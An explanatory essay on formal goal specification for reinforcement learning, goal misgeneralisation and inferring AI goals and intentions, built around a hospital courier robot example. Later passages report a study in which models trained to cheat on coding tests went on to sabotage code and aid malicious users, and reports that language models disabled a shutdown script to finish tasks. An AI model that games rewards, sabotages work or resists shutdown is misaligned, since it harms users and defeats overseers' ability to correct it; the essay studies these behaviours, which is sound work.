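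*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL formula can be translated into a reward machine for which any policy with the best average reward also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. Constructing the machine can be difficult because a robot may be able to collect points in a loop of good states without finishing the task. No such translation into discounted rewards exists, and average rewards are not enough without the machine's memory. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then waits forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that only waits, so no memoryless reward can favour the first.

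Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines because there is little point in hiding the reward function's structure from the learning algorithm when someone has to program that function anyway. An algorithm with access to the machine can take one trip down a corridor, calculate the rewards the trip would have produced from each state of the machine, and learn from all of them.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) instead trains a system that never observes the automaton and must learn its own representation of progress on the formula. If the system's predictions are accurate enough, this representation is provably equivalent to the automaton's state. However, an engineer can no longer look up the state in a separate program, because the record of progress is encoded in the network's internal values.

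### Networks that take the formula as input

Most of these methods train a network for one fixed formula. In newer work, a single network receives a different formula for each task, including formulas not used in training. Jackermeier and Abate train theirs on random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, with 1 point for completing a sequence and −1 for doing something forbidden. For a new formula, a program builds the automaton, lists the paths that lead to acceptance, and chooses the one with the highest estimate of success from the network. For the courier, the path is "reach d while avoiding n, then go on avoiding n". *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a formula of the same form, for reaching a goal without collisions, into a "reach" task and an "avoid" task.

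Across 16 complex formulas in three simulated worlds, DeepLTL's success rate ranged from 86 to 100 per cent, and that of an earlier method, LTL2Action, from 7 to 100 per cent. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, StructLTL, which describes each step to the network as a short logical formula and lets it take later steps into account. On a task that required carrying a crate to a certain region without putting it down on the way, StructLTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 67 per cent. The gap was wider when both networks were trained on combinations of at most two conditions and tested on three. StructLTL then scored between 77 and 97 per cent on six tasks, and DeepLTL between 4 and 78 per cent.

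*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on the same tasks. The table gives the methods' success rates for a simulated robot that drives between coloured zones.

| Method | What the network receives | Formulas like those in training | Unfamiliar formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the structure of the remaining formula | 58% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals chosen by a search through the automaton | 85% | 63% |
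| RAD-embeddings | a summary of the whole automaton | 92% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | only the current subgoal | 98% | 96% |

Every method did worse on unfamiliar formulas, and tasks that never end were harder to carry out safely. Depending on the test environment, DeepLTL broke a prohibition in 3 to 37 per cent of runs on these endless tasks, and GenZ-LTL in at most 5 per cent.

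There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. GenZ-LTL comes from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which the benchmark cites under the name Guo, so that paper and the benchmark may share an author. Jackermeier and colleagues also rank their own method, StructLTL, first on tasks that expose GenZ-LTL's weakness. In their test environment, entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear, so a robot that considers only its current subgoal can make the next one impossible. On the three tasks designed to test this, GenZ-LTL scored between 49 and 65 per cent and StructLTL between 92 and 94.

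These networks meet part of the causal condition for having a goal, since changing the formula sends the robot somewhere else. But the logic only governs how the basic sentences combine. The network has to learn during training what each one stands for, and Guo and colleagues list adapting to unseen basic sentences as an open problem. In most of these tests the basic sentences are colours, so "green" means green, whereas the courier's d is supposed to mean something other than a colour.

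### Goals that no finite training can guarantee

High success rates in simulation don't guarantee that an algorithm has found a near-optimal policy. The usual standard for such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct" learning. The engineer picks two small numbers, ε and δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy within ε of the best possible success rate after a limited number of trials. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on unknown facts about it.

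Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula meets this standard in all environments if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H moments of any run settle whether the formula is true. "The medicine arrives within 50 moments" is finitary, but F d and G ¬n are not.

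Their argument uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart. In the courier's terms, suppose that a strange lift has two unmarked buttons. One of them leads to ward 3 and the other to a basement with no way out, but each press works only with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In a second hospital the buttons are the other way round. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which succeeds eventually with probability 1. A robot that has never seen a press work has no evidence about which button is right, so in at least one of the hospitals its chance of choosing well is no better than a half. To learn a good policy with probability 1 − δ, the number of trial presses N must satisfy

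N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, that means at least 161 presses if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the engineer doesn't know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. The same problem arises for "never enter the basement" in the same two hospitals.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 50 presses, its choice of button changes the probability of success by at most 50p. When p is tiny, both buttons almost always fail, so a wrong guess is within ε of the best policy. When p is larger, a reasonable number of trials will reveal which button is which. Without a deadline, the choice of button determines whether the robot eventually succeeds, even if p is tiny.

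Yang and colleagues list several ways around the theorem. An engineer can use a finitary goal or supply some knowledge of the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give an algorithm that achieves the guarantee when given one additional parameter of this general kind. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that, without such help, learning can still approach the best policy in the limit, but nobody can tell after any finite time how close it has come.

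The theorem is probably less of an obstacle for a hospital than it sounds. Patients need medicine by a certain time, so the order should have had a deadline anyway instead of requiring delivery "eventually". The prohibition is a bigger problem, because the hospital wants the robot to stay out of the night ward for as long as it operates, and a guarantee for one shift is weaker than that.

### Always being able to return

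Other goals are hard to write as rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which tasks a reward can express if it is a single number (scalar) and depends only on the current state and action (Markovian). One class they examine is modal tasks, which concern what the robot could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state".

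The robot can obey this instruction without ever returning, so no record of its movements alone shows whether it has obeyed. With p for "the robot is in the pharmacy", where it starts, Rao and Georgeff's branching-time language can state the requirement as

inevitable(G optional(F p))

On every path, at every moment, some path leads back. LTL cannot express this, because its formulas concern a single course of events.

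Skalse and Abate define a task as an ordering of all possible policies from worse to better. A reward function expresses the task if ranking each policy π by J(π), the average discounted reward it earns, gives the same order. They prove that for any modal task, meaning one stated in terms of what is possible, and any single environment whose workings are known, some ordinary reward function gives the right order. But no single reward function gives the right order in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

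Suppose the courier robot can enter a stairwell whose door opens from both sides in one hospital but locks behind the robot in another. Entering the stairwell should lower the robot's score only in the second hospital, but an ordinary reward function gives that step the same score in both. An engineer who knows the building can list every place from which the robot couldn't get back and attach a penalty to each. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let a robot learn in a place that nobody has fully described.

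Their result depends on how they define a task. They note that if a task is just one desired policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, then a Markovian reward can express any task. The reward can simply give 1 point for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. They reject this definition because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

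That is a good reason to ask for more than one correct policy, although an engineer doesn't seem to need a complete ordering. A reward that ranked two disastrous policies in the wrong order would fail the complete-ordering definition but do no harm. The single-policy definition has a worse defect, because to write a reward that meets it, the engineer must already know what the robot should do in every situation, which leaves the robot nothing to learn.

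Suppose the hospital wants to compare policies first by how rarely they enter the night ward, and by speed only when they tie. The same paper shows that, except in degenerate cases, no scalar Markovian reward produces this ordering, because a single reward that combines two others must be a weighted sum of them. However heavy the weight on the night ward, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small enough risk of entering it.

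### Training on the logic directly

Instead of a reward, engineers can turn the formula itself into a quantity that gradient descent can improve. They replace true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. "And" becomes the smaller of two numbers, "not φ" becomes 1 minus the value of φ, F becomes the largest value over time, and G the smallest. Suppose that a network proposes a route and gives these probabilities for three moments:

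| | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| n | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

F d then has the value 0.9, and G ¬n has the value 0.7, because the probability of being in the night ward at moment 1 is 0.3. The whole formula takes the smaller value, 0.7, so the loss, which training is meant to reduce, is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The gradient of the loss depends only on the worst fault in the plan, so the next adjustment lowers the probability of being in the night ward at moment 1.

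The value of a goal depends on the arithmetic used for "and". Suppose the goal is to stay out of the night ward for 100 moments, with a probability of 0.99 at each. Its value is 0.99 if "and" takes the smallest value, but 0.37 if "and" multiplies the values. Both rules agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1, but training can change a half-trained network differently depending on which rule is used.

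A low loss means that the network's outputs nearly satisfy the formula on the training examples. This is weaker evidence that the plan meets the goal if the network itself estimates n, because training can then lower the loss either by changing the route or by making the network worse at recognising the night ward. Training cannot compute gradients through a real hospital, so this method needs a differentiable model of the building, and any error in the model carries over to the plan.

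The arrows of a possible-worlds model can be learnable parameters too. This looks like a way to solve the linking problem, since finding the right arrows was the hard part. Take the repainted door, and let a₂ and a₄ be the strengths, from 0 to 1, of the belief arrows from world 4 to world 2, where the door is green, and to world 4 itself, where it is white. If an arrow of strength a to a world where φ is false limits the value of Bel φ to 1 − a, then

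- Bel g has the value 1 − a₄
- Bel ¬g has the value 1 − a₂

Training on the statement Bel g drives a₄ to 0 and so produces the arrows that the first section drew by hand. It would produce the same arrows for any robot, because the only training data is the modeller's statement. If the modeller demands both Bel g and Bel ¬g, training removes both arrows and the loss falls to zero, but with no arrows left the robot counts as believing everything. Adding a loss term for axiom D would prevent this. A low loss shows only that some arrangement of arrows fits the formulas. Showing that it also fits the robot would require computing the arrows from the robot's activations and testing them against the robot's behaviour.

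### Checking the network afterwards

After training, engineers can try to prove that the network obeys the formula. Model checking of agent programs relies on a limited number of stored beliefs and goals. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so the checker has to analyze whole ranges of inputs at once.

The most common kind of unit in a network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two cases, and within any combination of cases the network is a linear formula. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of that size with an algorithm that avoids splitting most of the units into cases. The networks came from a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Later tools handle larger networks, mostly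 for questions about a single decision.

Temporal formulas are harder to check, because the network's action changes its next input. To check the courier's network over 10 moments, the engineer has to connect 10 copies of it to a model of the hospital, which turns 300 units into 3,000. In 2020 Michael Akintunde and colleagues showed that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system will ever reach a given state, and they limited their checks to a bounded number of steps.

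The engineer can sometimes prove G ¬n by checking only single steps. She looks for a set of situations that includes the starting point, excludes the night ward, and is closed, meaning that no single step takes the robot out of it. If she finds such a set, the formula holds for all time.

Some formulas about knowledge are no harder to check than formulas about plain facts. Suppose the robot may drive through a door only if it knows that the night ward isn't behind it. On the standard definition, the robot knows this if the night ward isn't behind the door in every reachable situation that produces the same activations. If the activations fully determine the robot's action, it drives through in all of those situations or in none. So if the robot never drives into the night ward, it knows that the night ward isn't behind any door it drives through, and the engineer only has to check that it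 never drives into the night ward. Rules that require the robot not to know something, such as a patient's diagnosis, don't simplify like this, and the checker has to compare different situations that produce the same activations.

### The green door earns the same reward

None of this settles what the trained robot is pursuing. Let e mean "the medicine is behind a green door", and compare two orders:

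- F d ∧ G ¬n
- F e ∧ G ¬n

Following either order earns the same reward on every training run, as with the two teams' reward functions in the first section. The orders' automata have the same structure and changed state together during training, so even a 100 per cent success rate in training supports both formulas equally. The logic specifies precisely how d combines with other sentences, but this doesn't help distinguish d from e.

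Tonight the door of ward 3 is white. If the laundry now has a green door, the robot may drive smoothly to the laundry, keep out of the night ward on the way, and hand over the medicine there. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues something other than the goal its reward expressed. The first engineer's reward was correct, so the failure does not come from a badly written reward. It is also different from a loss of ability, which would leave the robot wandering about or hitting walls when the door is white.

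If the range of inputs includes white doors, verification can catch the fault by producing a run in which the medicine goes to the laundry. The engineer can also repaint some doors during training so that only d reliably earns the reward. Both remedies require her to suspect that colour is the problem. Ward 3 may also have been the only ward at the end of a long corridor, or the only one with a humming ventilator, and each of these features gives another formula that fits the training runs.

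The best-known demonstration dates from 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained small networks to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the networks still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They ran past it much less often if the coin had been somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a network that has kept all its skills, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in larger systems with more varied training.

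For language models, some of the strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users in other settings, which no reward had encouraged. In one variation, the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct disappeared.

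This comparison closely resembles the courier's two formulas. Similar rewarded behaviour led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on the context in which the model learned it. Changing the wording was enough to prevent the spread, which suggests that such failures aren't inevitable. But the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same outcome.

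Evidence from finished models is easier to misread. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models disabled a shutdown script in order to finish a set of maths problems. Ambiguous instructions seem to explain part, but not all, of this behaviour, which looks like a trained drive to complete tasks overriding everything else. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they stated that allowing the shutdown did, the models they tested complied. Palisade then found that several models sometimes still interfered when instructed not to. Researchers could only separate these explanations by varying the instructions, much as the engineer has to vary the colour of the door.

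## Inferring goals and intentions from behaviour

The courier's training record fits "it wants to reach ward 3" and "it wants to reach the green door" equally well. Choosing between them without examining the network's internals requires studying what the robot does in other situations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of inference in terms of an agent's policy, its goal and a model of how the world responds to its actions. Given two of these, one can try to work out the third.

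| Known | To be found | Name |
|---|---|---|
| goal and world model | policy | planning |
| policy and world model | goal | inverse reinforcement learning |
| policy and goal | world model | the subject of Richens and colleagues' theorem |

People who watch a trained robot can learn at least part of its policy. To infer its goals, they also need to know its beliefs, which they can rarely observe directly.

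### From policy to goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. Researchers developed it partly so that machines could learn what people want by watching them. But people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, so what they do depends on how they choose as well as on what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents how an agent chooses as a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

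They give the observer every advantage, including a perfect model of the environment and complete knowledge of the policy. For the courier, suppose the observer knows that the robot goes to ward 3 when the door there is green, and to the laundry when ward 3 has a white door and the laundry a green one. At least five pairs produce exactly this policy:

| | What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
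| 1 | the medicine behind a green door | takes the best action |
| 2 | the medicine in ward 3 | takes the best action, but identifies ward 3 by a green door |
| 3 | the medicine kept away from green doors | takes the worst action |
| 4 | nothing, since every outcome has reward 0 | follows a fixed list of actions and ignores the reward |
| 5 | to do, in each situation, exactly what it does | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

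The third pair comes from the first by reversing both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. The fourth shows why the problem is completely general. Its planner returns π whatever reward it receives, so it is compatible with every reward function, and the policy alone rules none of them out. McGregor and colleagues found a similar freedom when a theorist may invent the environment the agent believes it is in, whereas here the environment is fixed and the theorist adjusts the agent's competence.

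Choosing the simplest pair does not reliably identify the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Pairs 4 and 5 consist of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest. Reversing a pair also takes very little code, so pair 3 is about as simple as pair 1.

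The shortest program for the robot's policy could itself work by applying a sensible planner to a sensible reward. The sensible pair would then be as short as any other, which weakens the claim that sensible pairs are always more complex than degenerate ones. The method still fails, because the reversed pair is only slightly longer, and a difference of a few symbols depends on the programming language. One could even design a language in which any chosen pair is the shortest.

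All five pairs predict the same journeys, so a nurse who only wants to know where the robot will go can use any of them. The choice of pair matters to anyone who plans to change the robot or act on its behalf. If engineers improve its ability to recognise wards, a robot described by pair 2 will start going to ward 3, while one described by pair 1 will still go to the laundry. A helper that guesses the wrong reward can do serious damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper with no information about the reward follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

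### What extra assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. In the courier example, a few modest ones narrow the possibilities considerably. Assuming that the robot doesn't deliberately choose the worst action rules out pair 3. Assuming that its choices depend on its reward rules out pair 4, and assuming that the reward depends only on where the medicine ends up rules out pair 5.

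The hospital cares about the difference between the two remaining pairs, 1 and 2. An observer could separate them by telling the robot that painters have changed the door, if it can understand the message. If the robot then goes to ward 3, pair 2 explains the change easily. If it still goes to the laundry, pair 1 looks like the better explanation, although the robot might have kept its false belief despite the message.

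The strongest common assumption is that the agent always acts optimally, but even this leaves some ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't alter which outcomes the agent prefers. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees the optimal policy in enough different environments. For the courier, that means buildings where ward 3 and the green door are in different places.

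A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the robot chooses ward 3 over the laundry nine times in ten, the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2, on a scale set by how noisy its choices are. This works well for random slips but badly for systematic mistakes, because a robot that mistakenly goes to the laundry whenever it sees a white door on ward 3 will seem to value the laundry very highly.

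Even if an agent plans reasonably, its behaviour in new situations isn't fully predictable. In 2025 Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assumed that a world model guides the agent, and used its known behaviour to derive bounds on what it could do in environments where nobody has watched it. When those bounds are wide, more recordings from the old environments wouldn't narrow them, just as watching an agent for a thousand more nights with a green door wouldn't show what it would do with a white one.

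### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

One can ask how well a particular goal accounts for a system's behaviour, instead of asking which goal the system has. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2024. The observer picks a candidate goal, finds the level of noise at which a noisily rational agent with that goal best predicts the system's actions, and compares these predictions with random guessing.

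Suppose the courier comes to many junctions where one of two corridors leads to ward 3, and takes the right corridor 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 0.9, while random guessing gives it 0.5. The average improvement, in bits per junction, is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A robot that always took the right corridor would score 1, and one that chose by tossing a coin would score 0.

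The score is useful for comparing candidate goals that make different predictions, but ward 3 and the green door get the same score on the training runs. The score also depends on which candidates the observer allows. Under the artificial reward in pair 5, every robot that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, even if it only drives in circles. The observer therefore has to limit the candidates to goals that would be worth ascribing, which is another normative assumption.

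Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use the abilities they have when given a goal. They measured those abilities separately on smaller tasks, estimated how well each model could do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compared this estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models fell short, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. Unlike an ordinary success rate, this comparison distinguishes failing to use an ability from lacking it. But the researchers chose the goal, so the result doesn't show what a model pursues when nobody has given it one.

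### From policy and goal to world model

Richens and colleagues take the goal as known and prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains a model of its environment. Their agents receive a goal written in LTL as input. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next moment or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

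The theorem assumes competence and nothing about how the agent thinks. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success,

where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

To extract the model, an algorithm gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records which option it chooses. Here is a small case, using the version in Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*. Suppose that each press of a lift button works with an unknown probability P. An engineer offers the robot two options, and its first movement commits it to one of them:

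- make the button work exactly r times in 9 presses
- make it work exactly r + 1 times in 9 presses

The engineer repeats the offer for each r from 0 to 8. If P is 0.72, a perfect robot prefers seven successes (probability about 0.28) to six (about 0.26) or eight (about 0.18). It would make the same choices for any P between 0.7 and 0.8, so the engineer estimates P as 0.75 from those choices alone, without watching the button.

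With more presses the intervals get narrower, and with a less competent robot their edges blur. Write P̂ for the estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.5/90 and the error is at most about 0.075, so the estimate would be between 0.425 and 0.575. A far less reliable agent, with δ = 0.9, has the same bound if it can handle goals of depth 901. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error can be almost five times P, so the agent needn't have learned that the event ever happens.

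### What the theorem takes for granted

The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to reach every state from every other. That last condition excludes the hospital with a basement that the robot can't leave. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent's policy isn't random, and say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn if it couldn't see the whole state.

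The theorem's most important assumption is that the goal is an input and the agent is good at pursuing it. A courier that treats "ward 3" as "the green door" meets this condition as long as the door stays green. If the door is repainted and the courier goes to the laundry instead, an engineer who still assumes it is good at reaching ward 3 would take the trip as evidence about the hospital's layout. The theorem therefore can't be used to check whether a network has learned the goal its developers gave it.

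The result also doesn't apply to myopic agents, which care only about the next moment. If the order is always "make the lift open at the next moment", the robot should press the button whether the button works 10 or 90 per cent of the time, as long as no other action works better. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no useful bound on any of the probabilities.

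They tested their procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with a hospital.

Lu and colleagues find a problem with demanding the same failure rate for all goals. They prove that for any δ below 1, a non-optimal agent that looks only at the present state and its goal will do worse than δ allows on some deep enough goal. Small faults add up over a long task. If a robot does each stage 1 per cent worse than it could, its chance of success after 230 stages is only about a tenth of the best possible.

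Their remedy is to certify one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For δ below 0.5, the error is then at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.037, half the earlier bound. But the second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the two bounds are equal at a depth of about 530, and beyond that the original one is tighter.

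A more practical drawback of the certificate is that its algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the robot's choices are consistent with that probability. An engineer must therefore already know how a particular lift behaves before she can use the certificate to confirm that the robot has learned this.

### Does the robot believe its world model?

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes the extracted probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan. They avoid calling the probabilities the robot's beliefs and make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. Halpern's definition of knowledge had the same gap, since a robot could count as knowing something that never affected its driving.

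One suggested variant comes closer to inferring belief. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same algorithm recovers that model, including any errors. For example, a robot's choices would reveal that it wrongly expects the left-hand lift to be faster. However, the observer has to assume, rather than prove, that the agent has such a model and acts consistently with it.

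Ashton notes that the law usually requires a person to have foreseen a result in order to have intended it, and that an algorithm trained without an explicit model may never predict the results of its actions. The theorem implies, however, that a robot competent at long tasks must encode such predictions somewhere in its policy. This may still not amount to foresight, because the robot might not use that information when it takes the action in question.

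### Intentions as reasons for acting

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Most people would say that he didn't intend to destroy the car. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a test to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the insurance money anyway, but he would still want to start it if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money, and the destruction of the car is a side effect.

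More exactly, suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. It intends a set of outcomes Y if guaranteeing those outcomes would make π̂ at least as good as π:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π.

Y must also be minimal, so that no smaller set would be enough. A larger set is sometimes necessary because an agent can have several reasons that are sufficient only together. Someone might give to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction, and give nothing if only one of these reasons applied.

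Suppose that delivery is worth 10 to the courier, waking the patients is worth −4, and the lift always works. Taking the lift is then worth 6, and staying in the pharmacy is worth 0.

| Guaranteed even if the robot stays | Value of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | the lift is better |
| the medicine is in ward 3 (d) | 10 | the robot intends d |
| the patients are awake (w) | −4 | the robot doesn't intend w |
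| both | 6 | as good as the lift, but d alone is enough |

The definition also works for the other hospital, where the lift is silent but the door of ward 3 opens only from the inside. The robot can ring the bell, which wakes a patient, or wait quietly outside. If a patient were sure to wake and open the door anyway, waiting would be as good as ringing, so the robot intends to wake someone as a means. The robot has the same belief linking d and w in both hospitals, but a causal model represents the two cases differently.

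The definition also requires that the outcome be fixed only in the circumstances where that is needed to make the alternative as good. So if a patient was going to wake at that moment whatever the robot did, the robot didn't intentionally wake her. An outcome can be intentional even if it was unlikely. In Ashton's example, an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss has still killed intentionally if he hits. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result.

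Ward and colleagues set BDI logics aside because these logics usually treat intention as primitive and don't combine easily with statistical learning. The first reason applies to Rao and Georgeff's logic but not to Cohen and Levesque's. The second is stronger, because a causal model has probabilities and utilities that one can fit to data, whereas an accessibility relation has neither.

However, the two approaches partly describe different things. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, and explicitly distinguish it from an intention for the future. Like Cohen and Levesque's definition, theirs doesn't distinguish a courier that stores its decision from one that keeps recalculating it, so Bratman's question of why an agent should stick to a decision doesn't arise. The missing distinction matters for predicting whether the robot will still be on its way in an hour,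 but not for judging whether it meant to wake the patients.

### Testing for intention without knowing the utilities

The definition requires the agent's utilities and causal beliefs, which observers rarely know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version for experiments. The experimenter guarantees an outcome in the environment, lets the agent adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. If it does, and no smaller change to the environment would have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome.

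They prove that the two versions agree when the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it maximises its expected utility after every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. This is a very strong assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said observers would need. It fixes the planner in advance, so any change in behaviour must come from what the agent wants.

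Without it, the test can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the courier robot has a safety reflex that stops its wheels whenever it detects people moving about. To find out whether the robot intends to wake the patients, an experimenter wakes them herself, and the robot stays where it is. Taken literally, the test implies that the robot had been taking the lift in order to wake them, although it was the reflex that stopped it.

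The test works much better for the CoinRun networks. One trained with the coin always at the far end still ran there when researchers put the coin directly in front of the player, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A network trained with coins in many places adapted, so by this test it intended to get the coin. A corresponding experiment for the courier would put the medicine in ward 3, behind its white door, and check whether the robot still looks for a green door.

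Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance. When he added that one was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it kept hinting until the user said the word. It did not stop hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

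A third case is more revealing because its result is unclear. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended him to learn this. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have learned from it what the text was about, which would be a change in what the model believed. Or the sentence may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful, which would be a change in what it was pursuing. Ward and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

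*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, turned the test into multiple-choice questions for models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. In the first version of one question, a user has a headache and the model suggests a painkiller. In the second, the user has already taken one. The model scores a point for helpful intent if it chooses a helpful answer in the first version and switches to a different helpful answer in the second. The largest models came close to a perfect score, and the smallest did worst.

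These scores measure understanding as much as intention, since a model that doesn't grasp why a second painkiller is pointless can't adapt, whatever its goal. The same study tested whether models would choose unethical means to a goal, and then stop when those means were no longer necessary. Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intent because it typically chose the unethical action whether or not it was necessary. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves ethically. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the same difficulties of interpretation apply to the newer models.

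### Two missing legs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, where you can often guess the third if you know the other two. It resembles the triangle of policy, goal and world model, but uses the agent's own beliefs instead of a correct model of the world. Smith et al. adopt Dennett's test of predictive success for ascribing beliefs.

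They argue that observers can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and use that guess to infer what it believes. A dog that stares at unattended food and waits until its owner leaves probably believes that its owner would stop it. With language models, observers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so a great many combinations of the two fit the same text.

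A model's beliefs are hard to identify because they can change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity. When they instead gave it a more dramatic role, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and then told it to stop playing a role and describe itself, it nearly always said that it was Gemini. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the others only got it to play a character. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said "I am Qwen", although the statement was false and its developers had trained it under another name.

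Goals are no easier to infer. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a language model wants to reduce its training loss to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Maximising fitness may describe the process that shaped the animal, but the animal doesn't think about it.

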